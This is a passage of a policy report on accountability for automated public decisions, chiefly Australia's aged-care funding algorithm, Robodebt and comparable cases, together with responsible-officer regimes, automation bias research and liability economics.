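Meanwhile Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, had introduced a bill to restore the override. The Senate passed it by early July, with only the governing Labor Party against. That same morning Rae promised a new procedure letting the official who signs off an assessment send a difficult case to the head of the department, who could use discretion. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, also reports Rae's claim that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months, which Egan calls unsubstantiated.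 Labor then moved to shut down debate on the bill, Aged Care Insite (2026) reported in August.

In its October report, the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show that a year earlier an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official admitted in the same email that the published rules left out the equations for the algorithm's third layer, which adjusts for complications in a person's situation. The two descriptions can both be right, because outsiders can't fully examine an algorithm if the department withholds part of it, even if the department itself can explain how it works. The department published more information on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before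 the report came out. EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman was still unsure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had decided in March that no further recommendations were needed, because the government had already reformed the budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those reforms deal with officials who mislead the bodies that oversee them. They don't require a different department to open its algorithm to inspection, and the Robodebt scandal evidently wasn't enough to make this one do so unprompted.

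If the review route for exceptional circumstances opens in January 2027 as planned, it will come 14 months after the override disappeared. An independent review of the tool is due in the first half of 2027.

### The four cases side by side

| | England's exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Aged-care tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Set grades from school records and teachers' rankings | Averaged yearly income to find debts | Scored applications for risk | Sets funding levels for care at home |
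| Scale | About 280,000 A-level grades lowered | More than 430,000 people | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | More than 200,000 assessments in the year before the override went |
| First serious warning | July 2020, parliamentary committee | Late 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, internal memo | October 2025, the department's own launch papers |
| Stopped or changed | 17 August 2020 | 19 November 2019 | October 2019 | Small changes from June 2026 |
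| What forced the change | Protests, the governing party's own members, the Scottish reversal | A court case the government was about to lose | Press and parliament, then a new court ruling | Patient groups and the Senate |
| Who lost what | Two senior officials lost their posts, and the minister stayed | Two findings of serious corruption and no prosecutions | A junior minister and later the cabinet resigned, and the prime minister returned | No reported loss of office |

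The warnings in the "first warning" row are hard to compare because the Robodebt and Dutch ones were internal legal advice, which the public could not act on, while the English one came from a committee that published its report. From the first wide public criticism, it took about five weeks to stop or change the system in England, almost three years for Robodebt and just over two years in the Netherlands.

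### What sped the pressure up and what slowed it

Four chosen cases can't prove what caused these differences, because the countries, laws and sums of money also varied, but they can show which explanations fail in at least one case.

English pupils all got their results on the same morning, and most knew what their teachers had expected, so they could see at once that something had gone wrong. Robodebt had more victims, but their letters arrived over months and years, and many people assumed the government's figures were right. Large numbers seem to matter most when people are affected at the same time and can compare the result with something. In aged care, the assessor often provides that comparison by telling a family that the level looks too low.

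It also seems to help when victims are organised, but they may win a concession only for themselves. People with motor neurone disease got a faster route seven weeks after their association criticised the scope of the Ombudsman's inquiry. Everyone else had to wait for a more general procedure. Older people and their families make up a large share of the electorate, but their votes did not guarantee a quick result.

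Rae made the aged-care promise on the morning the Senate passed the bill, which suggests that a hostile chamber has power over the government. But the government ignored a Senate committee that called for a halt to Robodebt in 2017. That committee could only make a recommendation. When a bill passes one chamber, the government has to vote it down in the other to stop it, and its own members have to defend that choice. Rae's promise may also have made it easier for Labor members to oppose the bill.

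The English government could change course unusually easily. It already had the teachers' grades, and universities needed an answer within days. By contrast, ending Robodebt meant giving up money already counted in the budget, and Rae has argued that an aged-care override would cost billions. Ministers probably give way faster when a substitute is ready and others bear most of the cost.

Some of the delay arose in the bodies that review government decisions. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the faulty approach for years. In Australia, officials misled the Ombudsman, and the legal question stayed out of public view because the department routinely gave way in individual cases. Claimants who win have little reason to keep fighting, so a department can lose many cases without having to change the rule.

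### Policy choices and software faults

A computer failing to follow its instructions does not seem to have been the main problem in any of these cases. In England, clerks applying the same rule by hand would have lowered the same grades, because the trouble came from the instruction to keep national results steady and the choice to do so using each school's past results.

Robodebt is a more mixed case, because people made the legal error, but automation multiplied it and removed the staff who might have noticed. Clerks averaging incomes by hand would also have raised unlawful debts, but far fewer, and some would have checked with an employer first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that automation, by removing the human element, was "a key factor in the harm".

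In the Dutch case, the repayments would have been just as harsh without a computer. The risk model affected who came under suspicion. Its use of nationality was a fault in the software's design, though people chose to include nationality.

The aged-care tool is the hardest to sort, because no one has measured how often it gets the level wrong. Removing the override was clearly a policy choice. Experts writing in Aged Care Insite note that the algorithm draws on 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, and argue that these errors compound. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the rest, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong score (1 − 0.95¹¹). But assessors use only the tests that a person needs, and one wrong score may not change that person's level. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The argument is a good reason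 to test the tool, but it is not evidence that the tool fails often.

Letting assessors override the result would have produced some of that evidence. If they seldom did so, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing could have some confidence in the results, while frequent overrides for the same kind of patient would show it where to look for problems. The department did plan to monitor how assessors used the limited override that remained. It said the purpose was to help assessment organisations deal with any use that broke the new guidance.

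## Naming an officer who must answer for the system

When a program gives someone too little home care, the assessor, the supplier, the department and the minister can each blame somebody else. One remedy is to appoint a *responsible officer* in advance, a named person who must answer for the system and faces a penalty for failing to take reasonable care over it.

Naming an officer is meant to make clear who is responsible for the system, but a name does little on its own. The officer's responsibilities must be written down, or people will argue afterwards about whether the holiday-pay rule belonged to the policy team or the engineers. The officer also needs the power to stop the system, because foreseeing a problem is useless if they can't act on it. A duty of reasonable care gives the forum a standard for judging the officer, and a personal penalty gives the officer a reason to meet it.

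In the simple model of an official's choice, automation cut the clerk's expected loss from 20 to 5. Naming one officer raises the share of the blame from 0.5 back to 1, which raises the expected loss to 10. That only just justifies a check with a burden of 10, because the appointment doesn't make faults easier to find. So a department that names an officer also has to pay for inspections and read the complaints it receives.

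A duty of reasonable care can give the officer a stronger reason to test than a rule that punishes every failure, and it is fairer. Suppose that proper testing would cut the chance of a serious public failure from 20% to 10%, and that the penalty would be a loss of 100 to the officer. If the officer is penalized for every failure, testing reduces the expected penalty from 20 to 10. If the officer is penalized only when a failure follows a lack of testing, testing reduces it from 20 to zero, because a careful officer is not penalized even when the program fails. But the officer has to know beforehand what counts as reasonable care, and this has been the hardest part to get right in practice.

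### The British regime for senior bankers

The most developed version comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and later to most financial firms. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, enforces it alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

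Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that the manager answers for. Banks also keep a map of how these statements fit together, so a gap between two managers should show up before anything goes wrong. Under the *duty of responsibility*, a regulator can penalise a manager if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for that activity at the time;
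3. the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or to stop it continuing.

The original law made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they had not. This could matter a great deal with software, because it may be hard to show what a careful manager would have noticed in a system that few people understand.

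Managers must also follow conduct rules. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that some apply to almost all staff, while others require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. Firms must report breaches to the regulator.

The regulators can fine managers or ban them from the industry. They also forbid firms to pay an employee's fine or insure against it, which rules out an *indemnity* (an arrangement in which someone else pays what a liable person owes). Managers can still be penalised after they leave the firm, whereas the Australian Public Service Commission could not penalise the Robodebt officials who had left.

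### Few fines and favourable surveys

The case closest to an automated decision concerned TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the platform's supplier properly or had enough evidence to support the supplier's assurance that everything was ready.

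This is a useful precedent for government because the PRA penalised a lack of checking and did not accept the supplier's word instead. But the penalty came five years after the failure and was about one six-hundredth of the bank's own fine.

Fines under the regime have been rare. One of the best known, £642,430 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was for trying to identify a whistleblower in the bank, so it is weak evidence of how carefully executives manage systems. Fines may be rare because managers take more care or because regulators seldom prove a case, and the number of fines alone doesn't show which.

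The regulators' two reviews of the regime cannot show how much misconduct it prevented, because neither compared banks inside the regime with similar banks outside it. Most firms surveyed for the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) thought the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. In the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, many senior managers were concerned about what "reasonable steps" meant in their business. They were reluctant to describe good practice themselves and often wanted the regulator to do it.

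The regime is becoming lighter. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets out an aim, shared with both regulators, to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust. A bill that would remove the more prescriptive requirements from the statute had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Paperwork can be reduced without weakening the duty, as long as the documents still show who answers for which system.

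### When the bank's decisions come from software

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, a report on the use of AI by banks and insurers. The committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks. It asked the FCA to publish, by the end of the year, practical guidance on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on AI.

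The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior role for AI. In many firms, attention will therefore fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, or the chief risk officer. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that, under the existing rules, a manager in charge of insurance claims could not escape responsibility by pointing to either of them. This seems right for government too. The head of a benefits programme knows what a wrong refusal does to a claimant and should not be able to hand that responsibility to the IT department.

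Addleshaw Goddard also describes a hard case in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, only faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame for approving the tool, although they consider this arguable under the current rules.

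Much depends on what the manager did after approving the tool. If it handled 20,000 cases a week, 1,000 people would suffer serious harm in the first week. Approval might have been reasonable on the evidence from the pilot, but leaving the tool running for months, or having no way to learn about the failures, would be hard to defend. An officer's duty therefore has to continue after the launch. Addleshaw Goddard similarly lists rapid response to problems among the things managers should concentrate on.

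The regulators have kept to their existing rules. In its reply to the committee, the FCA relied on the senior managers' regime and its general duty to protect consumers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, considered the regime robust where AI supports human decisions but expected difficulty in identifying who is responsible for more autonomous and opaque systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no one who responded to the review wanted to change the basic model of accountability. But the review set out five levels of AI autonomy and confirmed that the regime works well at only three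 of them.

On 19 October the FCA published the guidance that the committee had requested, *AI in financial services* (2026). It gives examples of good and poor practice, and governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins say they expect closer supervision to follow. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at another law firm, thought the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers had complained of the same uncertainty before AI became the issue.

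In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Firms and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use such systems, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The regulator has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to take action (Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). A few decided cases would probably teach managers more about what counts as reasonable steps than more guidance would.

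### What governments ask of their own officials

Governments have been more willing to impose personal penalties on bankers than on their own officials. The FCA applies the general principles of the regime to its own senior staff, after the Treasury Committee urged it to publish a map of their responsibilities. This helps outsiders find the right person, but adopting the principles voluntarily does not create an outside regulator that can fine a public body's managers.

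Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, places duties on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system. That official must complete an impact assessment before launch, test the system, monitor its results and make sure people get explanations. The directive sorts systems into four levels by likely impact, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. It sets no fine, but refers to measures under the Financial Administration Act, the general law on managing government money and staff, that can lead to discipline.

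Australia has required most federal agencies to appoint "accountable officials" for AI since 2024. Their main task is to see that the agency follows the government's AI policy, not to answer for the results of a particular system. A revised policy that took effect in December 2025 added accountable owners for individual uses of AI. Neither version sets a personal penalty, although the public service code of conduct still applies. A policy about AI may also miss programs that follow hand-written rules, such as Robodebt and the aged-care tool.

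Unless someone is legally the maker of a computer's decision, it may be unclear whether a decision exists that a claimant can challenge. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, addresses this problem in its guidance *Automated decision making*, updated in March 2026. Under the guidance, a law that lets a computer decide must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own, and the person is normally the minister, the head of the department or the chief executive.

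The same guidance also allows the nominee to be an organisation with its own legal personality, which fits poorly with the demand for a natural person. It mentions no penalty. A head of department could therefore be the legal maker of 20,000 decisions a week without testing the program or reading any of its results. If the nominee is identified by job title, responsibility also passes to the next holder of the post, who may never have approved the system.

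Article 26 of the EU's AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk AI, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The organisation pays the fine, not the person overseeing the system, and each member state decides whether, and how far, its public bodies can be fined. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems.

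| Arrangement | Who answers | Personal penalty | Penalty for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers' regime | A manager with a written area of responsibility | Fine, ban or public censure | Fine |
| Canadian directive | The senior official in charge of the programme | No set penalty, though discipline is possible | No fine |
| Australian AI policy | An accountable official, and now an owner for each covered use | None of its own, though the code of conduct applies | None |
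| Australian drafting guidance | The person whom the law treats as the decision-maker | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | The organisation, through trained overseers | None in the Act | Fine, but states may limit or exclude fines for public bodies |

All the public-sector versions help show who should answer for the system. Only the banking regime also has an outside body that can judge an individual manager and impose a fine that the employer is not allowed to reimburse.

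### A duty to ask whether the software works

British officials may already have a legal duty to check their software. The argument rests on the *Tameside* duty, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to abolish them. Teachers had threatened not to help with selection, so the secretary doubted that the council could do it in time. The secretary lost the case because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

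In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the duty extends to the AI system's suitability and reliability. An official would then need to know about the system as well as the facts of the claimant's case. How much they would need to know about the system would depend on the applicable law and on how heavily they relied on the system.

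The duty to inquire could fill a gap in UK law. Since February 2026, people have had specific rights, including the right to human intervention, over significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. Huq points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI shaped the result. A department could therefore avoid them by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision, but the duty to inquire would still apply to that official.

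Courts rarely find a breach, because authorities choose for themselves what to investigate and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Showing that another test would have been sensible is not enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig argues that courts should review decisions more strictly when AI contributes heavily to them. Huq thinks the present standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on whether that recommendation is reliable.

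Huq's argument is plausible, and a 2020 ruling on a different duty supports it. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken equality law by never trying to satisfy itself that its facial-recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

Even if courts adopt Huq's view, the official who failed to inquire would not face a fine. A claimant would have to sue, and the court could then cancel the decision and tell the authority to make it again. Compensation would need a separate legal basis. The department would bear the cost and the embarrassment, and a manager might raise the matter with the official. The duty is therefore most useful as a definition of reasonable care. If an officer must show what they asked about a system's reliability before using it, a forum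 has something specific to judge.

### Whether answerable people check more

All of this assumes that people watch a machine more closely if they have to answer for its mistakes. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

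Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the assumption in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using students in a simulated flight task. An automated aid helped the students monitor instruments, but it was sometimes wrong, and they could check the instruments directly. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Being accountable for speed or for a separate tracking task did not have this effect. A benefits manager who asks operators to explain only their processing times should therefore not expect them to catch more of the program's errors.

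Professionals may be harder to influence. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator two years earlier, telling pilots they were accountable did not reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots are so used to answering for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little. But the sample was small, and the pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful people anyway.

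The problem persists with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six cases. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the first, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI and could reject the advice.

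That trial did not vary whether the doctors had to justify their answers, so it can't show whether accountability would have helped. A benefits office could test this by planting known errors in the files of two groups of operators and telling only one group that they would have to explain a sample of their decisions.

### When the human is there to take the blame

In the laboratory, accountability worked on people who had the time and information to check. The people Elish calls "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a machine's failure, often lack one or both. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light suggested to operators that a valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still stressed the operators' errors.

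Blame was less clear-cut in a later case, in which an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened. Penalising the driver alone did not change those decisions.

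Experiments with bank teams found that people hold an employee more responsible when the other team member is an AI system, so if a department names a junior reviewer, the public may accept that person as the culprit. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe, which lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

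Santoro (2026) raises a related objection in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describing an "oversight fallacy" in which a person reviews results after others have made the important choices about goals and data. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a care algorithm scored someone correctly but can't question how much weight it gives to dementia. Santoro also separates administrative mistakes, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly between efficiency and equal treatment. An official can reasonably answer for administrative mistakes, but a minister should answer for political ones.

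A well-known example of nominal review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* recounts that Cigna's doctors reportedly rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which counted more than 300,000 rejections over two months. Cigna disputes the reporters' description of the system and calls it a simple tool that speeds up payment. But if the figure is right, doctors formally made these decisions and could not have read the files.

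### How many reviewers real checking would take

If a department makes 20,000 decisions a week and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 1,667 hours. At 38 hours a week, that requires 44 full-time reviewers, with no allowance for leave, training or meetings. If those took up a quarter of the reviewers' time, the department would need 59. A single reviewer working a full week would have less than seven seconds for each decision.

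Five minutes may not be enough for a difficult claim, and many simple payments need no review. But a department that automates to save money is unlikely to hire 44 people to repeat the work, and if it assigns three or four, it knows in advance that they can't do the job. *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes asking which arrangements for review, explanation and correction would grow with the system if its use increased a hundredfold.

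A responsible officer can check the system without reading every file. Suppose the officer has staff check 400 randomly chosen decisions a week. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, so one reviewer can do it. If a fault affects 1% of all decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected file is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the reviewer has only a 50% chance of recognising the fault in each affected file, the chance of catching it in a given week is still about 87%.

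Random checks are worse at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in a thousand has only about a 33% chance of appearing in each week's sample, so the officer should also sample heavily from refusals, unusual cases and complaints. Sampling gives the officer a good chance of learning that a rule is wrong while there is time to correct it and search for everyone affected, though it won't help every claimant whose file stays unread.

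Some financial regulators seem to be moving in this direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This is probably right for very large systems, but someone still has to look at individual cases, or the officer will have no basis for judging the system.

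### What separates an officer from a scapegoat

Under Davies's law, the person who answers for a system must be able to change it, which rules out an aged-care assessor but not the chief executive of Australia's disability insurance agency. The officer must also be able to stop the system in practice. An officer will hesitate to switch off a system that calculates payments if no staff can take over the work or the department has already budgeted for the savings, so the department needs a fallback before launch.

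The officer also has to accept the job before anything goes wrong, and needs enough time, staff and access to test the system. If a supplier's contract keeps the model secret, the officer should be able to refuse to sign, as *Bridges* suggests a public body sometimes must. If the department names an official only after a scandal, that person had no reason to take more care beforehand, and penalising them mostly protects others.

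The forum should judge the officer on what they could have known and done at the time. For a benefits system, reasonable steps might include running past claims through the program, checking a sample every week, reading complaints for patterns and stopping the system within a set time once a serious fault appears. A written list of these steps helps careful officers defend themselves, but officers may do only what it requires, so the forum needs some freedom to ask whether the checks made sense for that system.

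An outside body should make that judgement, since a department that investigates its own officer may prefer to blame someone junior. The officer should pay the penalty personally, even after changing jobs, but it should not be so severe that nobody competent will take the post. The Treasury Committee heard evidence that fear of personal liability may already be holding back the use of AI in some firms. In a benefits office, excessive caution could leave claimants waiting longer for money they need.

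Civil servants also differ from bankers in that a minister can order them to go ahead. Britain already has a procedure for a similar conflict over spending. The top official in each department answers personally to parliament for the department's money, and must ask the minister for a written direction before carrying out a proposal that is improper or poor value. The minister then takes responsibility, and the department normally publishes the direction. A responsible officer who considers a program unsafe to launch could have the same right. The minister could still insist, but would have to do so in writing and answer for the result.

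## Making someone pay for the harm

A fine on a responsible officer gives nothing to a claimant who lost her home because her claim was wrongly refused. *Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm caused, can compensate her, and the prospect of paying may also make the payer more careful. In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell worked out when that prospect makes the payer careful enough. The payer has to control the risk, expect victims to sue, and have enough money to cover the harm. If one of these conditions fails, the payer may save money by taking too little care.

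### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose a faulty rule in a benefits program will cause 10,000 wrong refusals in a year, and each will cost the claimant £1,000. The total harm is £10 million. An audit costing £1 million would find the rule in time and prevent all of it. But if only 2% of the victims sue and win, the department pays £200,000, so it saves £800,000 by skipping the audit.

Let *H* be the total harm, *C* the cost of the audit and *q* the share of the harm that the department expects to pay for. The audit is worthwhile for the public when *H* > *C*, but it saves the department money only when *q* × *H* > *C*, which in this example means *q* has to be above 10%.

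| How victims claim | Number paid | Payment to each | Department pays | Does a £1 million audit save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | 200 | £1,000 | £200,000 | No |
| Individual claims with fivefold damages | 200 | £5,000 | £1 million | Break-even |
| Class action that 30% join | 3,000 | £1,000 | £3 million | Yes |
| Class action covering everyone | 10,000 | £1,000 | £10 million | Yes |

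Realistically, few victims will claim, because many never learn that the refusal was wrong and a lawyer may charge more than the £1,000 at stake. Courts could make up for this by awarding more than the loss, but they would have to award each of the 200 winners 50 times what they lost to make the department pay for the full harm.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint and share one set of lawyers. Software makes this easier because a faulty rule treats every victim alike, so a court can judge it once instead of examining many clerks' different mistakes separately.

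### Liability with and without fault

Under *fault-based* liability, the payer owes money only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict* liability, it owes money for any harm it caused, however careful it was.

Suppose every victim can claim, but the audit would prevent only 80% of the errors. Under a fault-based rule, a department that audits pays £1 million for the audit and nothing to the remaining victims, because it was careful. Under strict liability, it also pays those victims £2 million. Auditing is much cheaper than paying £10 million, so the department would audit under either rule.

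They differ over whether the department should automate at all. If the program saves £2.5 million in staff costs, a fault-based rule leaves the department £1.5 million better off after the audit, even though claimants lose £2 million. Under strict liability the department ends up £500,000 worse off, so it has a reason to keep its clerks or find a better program. (This ignores the clerks' own mistakes, which could reverse the result.)

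Strict liability is also easier to enforce when software makes the decision. The claimant has to show that the refusal was wrong and caused a loss, but not what a careful engineer would have tested. It suits clear errors, such as counting holiday pay as wages, much better than decisions with no single right answer, because the department could not know in advance which of those a court would call wrong.

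### Officials who are sued but don't pay

The three possible payers meet Shavell's conditions to different degrees.

| Payer | Controls the risk? | Likely to face a claim? | Able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual official | Only if they can change or stop the system | Seldom, where the law protects officials | Not for a fault that affects thousands |
| Public body | Yes | Yes, if the law lets people sue it | Yes, out of taxes |
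| Supplier | Controls the code, but often not the rule behind it | Only if claimants can find out who built what | Up to the limit of its assets and insurance |

An official with £50,000 in savings can't lose more than about £50,000, whether the program harms 100 people or 10,000. Once the harm exceeds that amount, further harm gives the official no extra financial reason to be careful.

Two kinds of protection often keep officials from paying. Immunity prevents the victim from winning the case, while an indemnity makes the employer or someone else pay.

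American officials have "qualified immunity" unless they broke clearly established law. Two supervisors at Michigan's unemployment agency relied on it after people sued over false fraud findings by the agency's software. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a claim against them continue and did not accept that using a computer made the law less clear. By the time of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), only four claimants were left, because the trial judge had refused to allow a class action. The evidence showed that all four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court found no earlier case that clearly made such procedures unlawful, so the supervisors won.

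English law also protects benefits officers from negligence claims. In the late 1980s, the Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an officer who had refused unemployment benefit did not owe the claimant a duty of care. The claimant could appeal against the refusal, and the judges thought parliament had intended that to be the remedy. An appeal can restore the benefit, but it usually brings no compensation for a home lost in the meantime.

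If an official does lose in court, the employer nearly always pays. For *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) collected records from 44 of the largest American police agencies for the years 2006 to 2011. Officers contributed in about 38 of the roughly 9,225 civil rights cases that victims won or settled (0.41%), and paid about US$150,000 of the more than US$730 million involved (0.02%). Governments paid even when their own rules forbade it, and even when they had dismissed or prosecuted the officer. In several cases the government's lawyers threatened to withhold indemnity to get a cheaper settlement, but the government paid anyway.

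Employers have the same reasons to pay compensation on behalf of benefits officials as on behalf of police officers. An employer that refuses to pay leaves the victim with little, upsets its staff and may have to argue in public that its own employee acted wrongly. Britain takes this choice away for bankers' fines by banning employers from paying them, but a similar ban on paying compensation would hurt victims, since most officials could not pay it themselves.

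### Whether governments care about the money

That leaves the public body as the usual payer. Shavell's theory assumes that the payer wants to keep its money, which is reasonable for a company. In 2000 the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that this assumption fails for governments. A factory that has to pay US$1,000 for its pollution will go on polluting only if polluting earns it more than that. Officials don't keep the money a government saves, and taxpayers fund what it pays out. Officials respond to votes, so a payment influences them only if it hurts them politically.

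Levinson thought that making governments pay could have disappointing or even perverse results. For example, compensation might make a harmful scheme easier to continue by satisfying the people most likely to campaign against it.

The main reply is that payments do hurt a government politically, because they use up money that voters wanted for something else. How much this matters depends on the size of the bill, and few voters would notice one that takes up a tiny share of the budget. Schwartz told CBS News that New York City can pay out hundreds of millions of dollars and still spend less than 1% of its budget.

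Payments might have more effect if they came out of the budget of the agency at fault and that budget wasn't raised to cover them. Schwartz's later study *How Governments Pay* (2016) found that about half of the police agencies in 100 jurisdictions helped pay for lawsuits against them. Some paid millions a year but hardly felt it, because of how their jurisdictions set their budgets. If a city expects its police to pay US$5 million in damages and raises their budget by the same amount, the department doesn't have to cut other spending.

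Inquest, an American magazine on criminal justice, published a proposal to give a department a yearly allowance for lawsuits, based on what it expects to pay. This can work if the department keeps what it doesn't spend and has to cover any excess from the rest of its budget. A benefits office would then have a reason to audit its software. But it might cover the excess by cutting the staff who answer claimants' calls, so the government would need to decide in advance which spending to protect.

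### What Robodebt cost, and who paid

The Australian government will have lost up to A$660.5 million on Robodebt through two settlements, plus the cost of running the scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and collected about A$751 million. It had to return that money, and it also paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million under a new one, which the court approved in June 2026.

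The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the two settlements plus the full A$1.763 billion in debts, so it probably includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and was never owed.

The prospect of losses on this scale did not stop the government from starting the scheme, even though government lawyers had already warned that it might be unlawful. This may be partly because the savings were expected years before any compensation would be due. The government expected the 2015 package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, whereas most of the compensation will reach victims between late 2026 and 2028. Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, was prime minister when the 2021 settlement was made but had lost office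 before the larger one.

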